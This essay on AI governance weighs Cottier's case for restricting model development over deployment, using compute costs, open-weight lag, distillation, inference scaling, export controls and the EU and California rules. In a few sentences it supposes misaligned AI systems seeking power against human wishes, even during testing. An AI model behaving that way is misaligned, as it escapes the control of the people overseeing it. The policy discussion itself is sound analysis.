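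Anthropic has since done this on a scale he did not anticipate. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, found that its compute spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in the year to September 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Its compute had cost more than $28 billion since the start of 2023, so customers must have paid for most of it. Investors' money matters more for future spending, since Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of it, nearly all on compute and infrastructure.

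Cottier did not expect this route to let many others catch up, because the leading developers could use it too and had a head start. He forecast that they would keep their lead and perhaps extend it, and concluded that the number of actors that could afford to deploy the most advanced models independently would probably not increase much.

The forecast about the leaders has held up fairly well. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Google DeepMind, both already among the leaders in 2022, had the most compute of any AI developer at the end of 2025, with the equivalent of about 1.7 million and 1.6 million NVIDIA H100 chips. Anthropic had about 1.2 million. Smaller developers remain far behind. OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 cost more than 20 times what either MiniMax or Z.ai spent in a year. But a newcomer with enough capital could join the leading group. Elon Musk founded xAI only in 2023, and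 by the end of 2025 it had the equivalent of about 600,000 H100s.

His conclusion about who can deploy advanced models has held up less well, because a company no longer has to develop such a model before deploying it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. American hosting companies such as Fireworks now run it for paying customers.

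## Whether governance should target development or deployment

Cottier's argument for focusing on development was roughly this:

1. Developing a model takes much more compute and talent than deploying it, so fewer actors can do it and it is easier to limit.
2. Developers are in the best position to deploy their own models. They have much of the expertise already, they can reuse the compute they trained on, and they possess the model first and can keep it private.
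3. Governance should therefore give priority to limiting who can develop models.

In a footnote, Cottier added two reasons to target development that he thought might be stronger. Diffusion that helps people develop models speeds up AI progress more than diffusion that helps people run them, which leaves less time to prepare. He also thought that much of the risk of an existential catastrophe came from misaligned AI systems that seek power against human wishes, rather than from people misusing AI. Limiting who can run a model would do less to reduce the risk from misalignment.

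Neither of these reasons depends on what deployment costs. The misalignment reason is more persuasive, because a power-seeking system could do harm while its developer is still testing it, before any rule about deployment applies. But deployment still matters for this risk, since a million copies of a misaligned model have more opportunities to do harm than one copy on a test server.

### The defence after the correction

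Cottier kept his advice after the February 2023 correction partly for those other reasons. He also made a new argument that training is still the greater barrier, because a developer has to pay for nearly all of it up front, while a deployer can start small and grow gradually.

Cottier estimates that deploying a GPT-3-like model costs far less than developing one. Someone with $130,000, which is 1% of his estimated cost of developing a GPT-3 replica, could have rented a server and run BLOOM for about a year and a half.

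Calling the compute barrier to development "all-or-nothing" overstates it, because a developer with less compute can still train a weaker model. By DeepMind's scaling formula, a developer with a tenth of the compute needed to match GPT-3's predicted loss of 2.00 could train a 5-billion-parameter model on 350 billion tokens and reach a loss of about 2.14. The barrier is sharp only for a developer who needs a particular level of ability.

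The defence isn't enough to establish the conclusion. It shows that development is the easier stage to restrict, but restricting it limits harmful use only if the remaining developers also control who uses their models. The correction also undermines the idea that developers can simply reuse their training compute for deployment. Moonshot AI had enough compute to develop a leading model, Kimi K3, but not enough to serve everyone who wanted it. It stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling the model in July 2026 because demand exceeded its computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*).

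### Published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can run it without paying to develop their own. The high cost of development therefore limits access only until someone publishes the weights of a similarly capable model, which has recently taken a few months. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of overall capability. The gap in scores was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

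In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a different index and got a similar answer. For each open-weight model, he looked for the date when a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. His figures for earlier releases show no clear trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta published it in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and Kimi K3 was 95.

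The real lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post comparing results on 17 benchmarks, estimated it at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Raschka also points out that the leading labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

A policy that reduced the number of developers from twenty to five would do little to limit deployment if one of the five published its weights. The policy would also have to work across borders. If the United States had stopped its companies from publishing weights, the lag on 3 December would still have been 93 days, because the leading open-weight model is Chinese. If every Chinese developer had stopped publishing weights and Amazon had not, the lag would have been about six months.

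The decision to publish a model's weights is therefore worth targeting separately. This partly supports Cottier, because nobody can recall weights after publication and any control has to come before that. But the control would apply to what a developer may release, rather than to who may develop a model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on open-weight AI, found no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly. It proposes tiers of access based on a risk assessment.

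### Cheaper training and imitation

The development barrier also falls by itself over time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe a model's performance p as a function of the money i that a developer spends on training compute:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts dollars into operations and improves as chips perform more operations per dollar, while f_a converts operations into performance and improves with better algorithms. Progress in either makes a given level of performance cost less, so more actors can reach it (the access effect). It also lets a given budget buy better performance (the performance effect).

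The access effect can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues cite a report from the company Mosaic that in 2022 Mosaic could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the 2020 price, a slightly larger fall than Cottier's sevenfold estimate.

The performance effect keeps the leaders ahead. If a dangerous ability appears above a certain level of performance, the largest investors reach it first, then mid-sized companies, and eventually individuals. By the time mid-sized companies reach it, the largest investors have something more capable, and they extend their lead if their budgets grow faster than everyone else's. The lead shrinks only where better performance stops being useful, as with reading handwritten digits, which software has done with over 99% accuracy since the early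 2000s.

This matters for Cottier's advice because the number of actors who can develop the most advanced model may stay small while the number who can develop any particular dangerous model keeps growing. Limits on the largest developers would cover new dangers when they first appear but would not contain them permanently. Pilz and colleagues likewise conclude that overseeing large compute investors helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time".

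In their basic model, actors can use only what they train themselves. In practice, a follower can also send many queries to a leading AI model and train its own model on the answers, a form of distillation. The follower still needs compute and skilled staff, but it gets some of the benefit of the leader's research without paying for it. The savings are uncertain and probably vary by task.

Distillation makes it harder to treat development and deployment as separate targets. Every company that sells access to a leading model gives competitors a chance to distill it, so restrictions on deployment, such as usage limits and checks on customers, can help protect the barrier to development. Cottier quotes the researcher Toby Shevlane, who said that OpenAI designed the GPT-3 API, including its caps on use, to prevent users from stealing the model.

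### Compute spent at the time of use

Cottier's estimates treat the cost of running a model as fixed for a given amount of text. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have improved results by letting a model do more computation on each request, often by having it reason at length before it answers. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites an estimate that increasing inference compute tenfold can improve performance as much as increasing training compute 3 to 10 times. The gains often level off after inference compute has increased by a few orders of magnitude.

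If much of a model's ability comes from compute used at inference, the cost of running it is also a barrier to deployment. A model that needs 100 times more compute per task can do only 1% as many tasks on the same chips. Someone who steals or downloads the weights still has to pay for that compute, so Ord expects open weights to become somewhat less valuable to users and somewhat less worrying to governments.

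The exception is a user who needs only a few answers. Ord gives the example of someone seeking information on how to acquire chemical or biological weapons, who could spend heavily on a handful of questions and might get what they need from a weaker model. High inference costs would therefore seriously hinder a propaganda campaign with billions of posts, but would only slightly hinder an attacker with a single important question, who is the greater concern for anyone worried mainly about catastrophes.

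The barrier may not last long either. A hundredfold increase in cost would disappear in less than two years if prices fell 13-fold a year, the rate Roodman and Bye measured, and in about three years at the 4.7-fold rate they found for older levels of ability.

In February 2025, Ord wrote in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that rapid growth in inference during deployment would "derail" governance based on training compute. By October he had softened this to "potentially undermine", and he argued against abandoning such rules because the most capable models would probably still be trained with a lot of compute.

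Developers can also use the extra inference during training. They let a model reason at length, train a new model to give equally good answers without the reasoning, and repeat. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved this way. Its final version had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, while the best human players were rated in the low 3,000s. When Ord wrote, labs had not shown that this could work as well for language models. If it did, a company could make its best model much more capable before anyone outside knew, and rules that apply only at deployment would come too late. This possibility supports Cottier's focus on development.

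### What governments have done

Governments have mostly used training compute to choose which models to regulate, without limiting who may develop them. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 1E+25 operations, about 30 times as many as GPT-3's, and places extra duties on its developer. President Biden's executive order, since rescinded, required companies to report on models above 1E+26. California's SB 53 uses the same figure and a revenue threshold to decide which companies must follow its transparency rules.

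Compute appeals to regulators because it is the scarcest ingredient in AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI has no counterpart to plutonium or enriched uranium, materials that governments can keep from most people. Advanced chips come closest, since one company, Taiwan's TSMC, dominates their production.

But training compute is an unreliable guide to ability, as estimates from Epoch AI's index show:

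| Model | Weights | Training operations | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | closed | 2.1E+25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | closed | 5.0E+26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | closed | 6.6E+25 | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | open | 5.8E+24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 is below the EU's compute threshold but scores far higher than GPT-4, which is above the threshold. It scores about the same as Grok 4, which took over 80 times as much compute. Epoch AI calls its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but they would have to be wrong by a large factor to change the overall comparison.

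Heavy use of inference makes the problem worse. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 1E+24 operations that uses 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 1E+27. Under the estimate he cites, it would perform like a model trained with about 8E+25 to 1E+28 operations, if the gains didn't level off first. Even the low end is well above the EU threshold. The EU has some flexibility, because its AI Office can also designate models by their capabilities, and under its code of practice, developers should take inference compute into account. California would have to change its law to do the same.

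The EU's rules also combine development and deployment. Training compute determines which models the strictest rules cover, but Ord notes that oversight begins only when a developer places the model on the EU market. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. This gives the Commission leverage over companies that want European customers, but much less over a model that a company uses only internally.

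Export controls on chips are closer to what Cottier recommended, because they can limit who can develop an advanced model. They also restrict deployment, since developers train and run models on much the same chips. Open weights weaken the restriction on deployment, because a developer short of chips can publish its model and let companies with plenty of chips host it, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. Ord expects export controls and the monitoring of data centres to become less effective as inference grows, because many more companies can supply compute for inference than for a large training run.

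### Buying time or building resilience

Some critics think that limiting development is the wrong priority. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They want governments to make resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, central to managing AI risks, and call it the most neglected defence today. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor called nonproliferation "brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint", whereas resilience spreads defences across society.

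The short lag of open-weight models is good evidence for the view of Kapoor and colleagues. But they also accept that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", and supporters of limits on development can reply that gaining time is the purpose of those limits. Pilz and colleagues argue similarly that society can prepare in the period between a leading developer's discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious users. For example, a developer could use its best model to find and fix software vulnerabilities before malicious users can exploit them with weaker models, and a government could require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences.

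How much a delay helps depends on the defence. Three or four months may be enough to fix many software flaws, but is probably too short to pass a law on DNA screening and get laboratories to comply. A government that expects so little warning would have to start on the slower defences before anyone has found the dangerous ability, which is much of what Kapoor and colleagues ask for.

Resilience also has limits. Pilz and colleagues warn that some technologies may favour attackers so strongly that even a better model can't provide an adequate defence. For example, an AI system that is very good at predicting toxicity may not easily find cures for poisons designed with a somewhat weaker system. They add that advanced models may be hard to use for defence if they are hard to control. In such cases, they think governments may have to restrict development or diffusion directly. Cottier's case for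 focusing on development is strongest in these cases, because he was worried mainly about misaligned systems.
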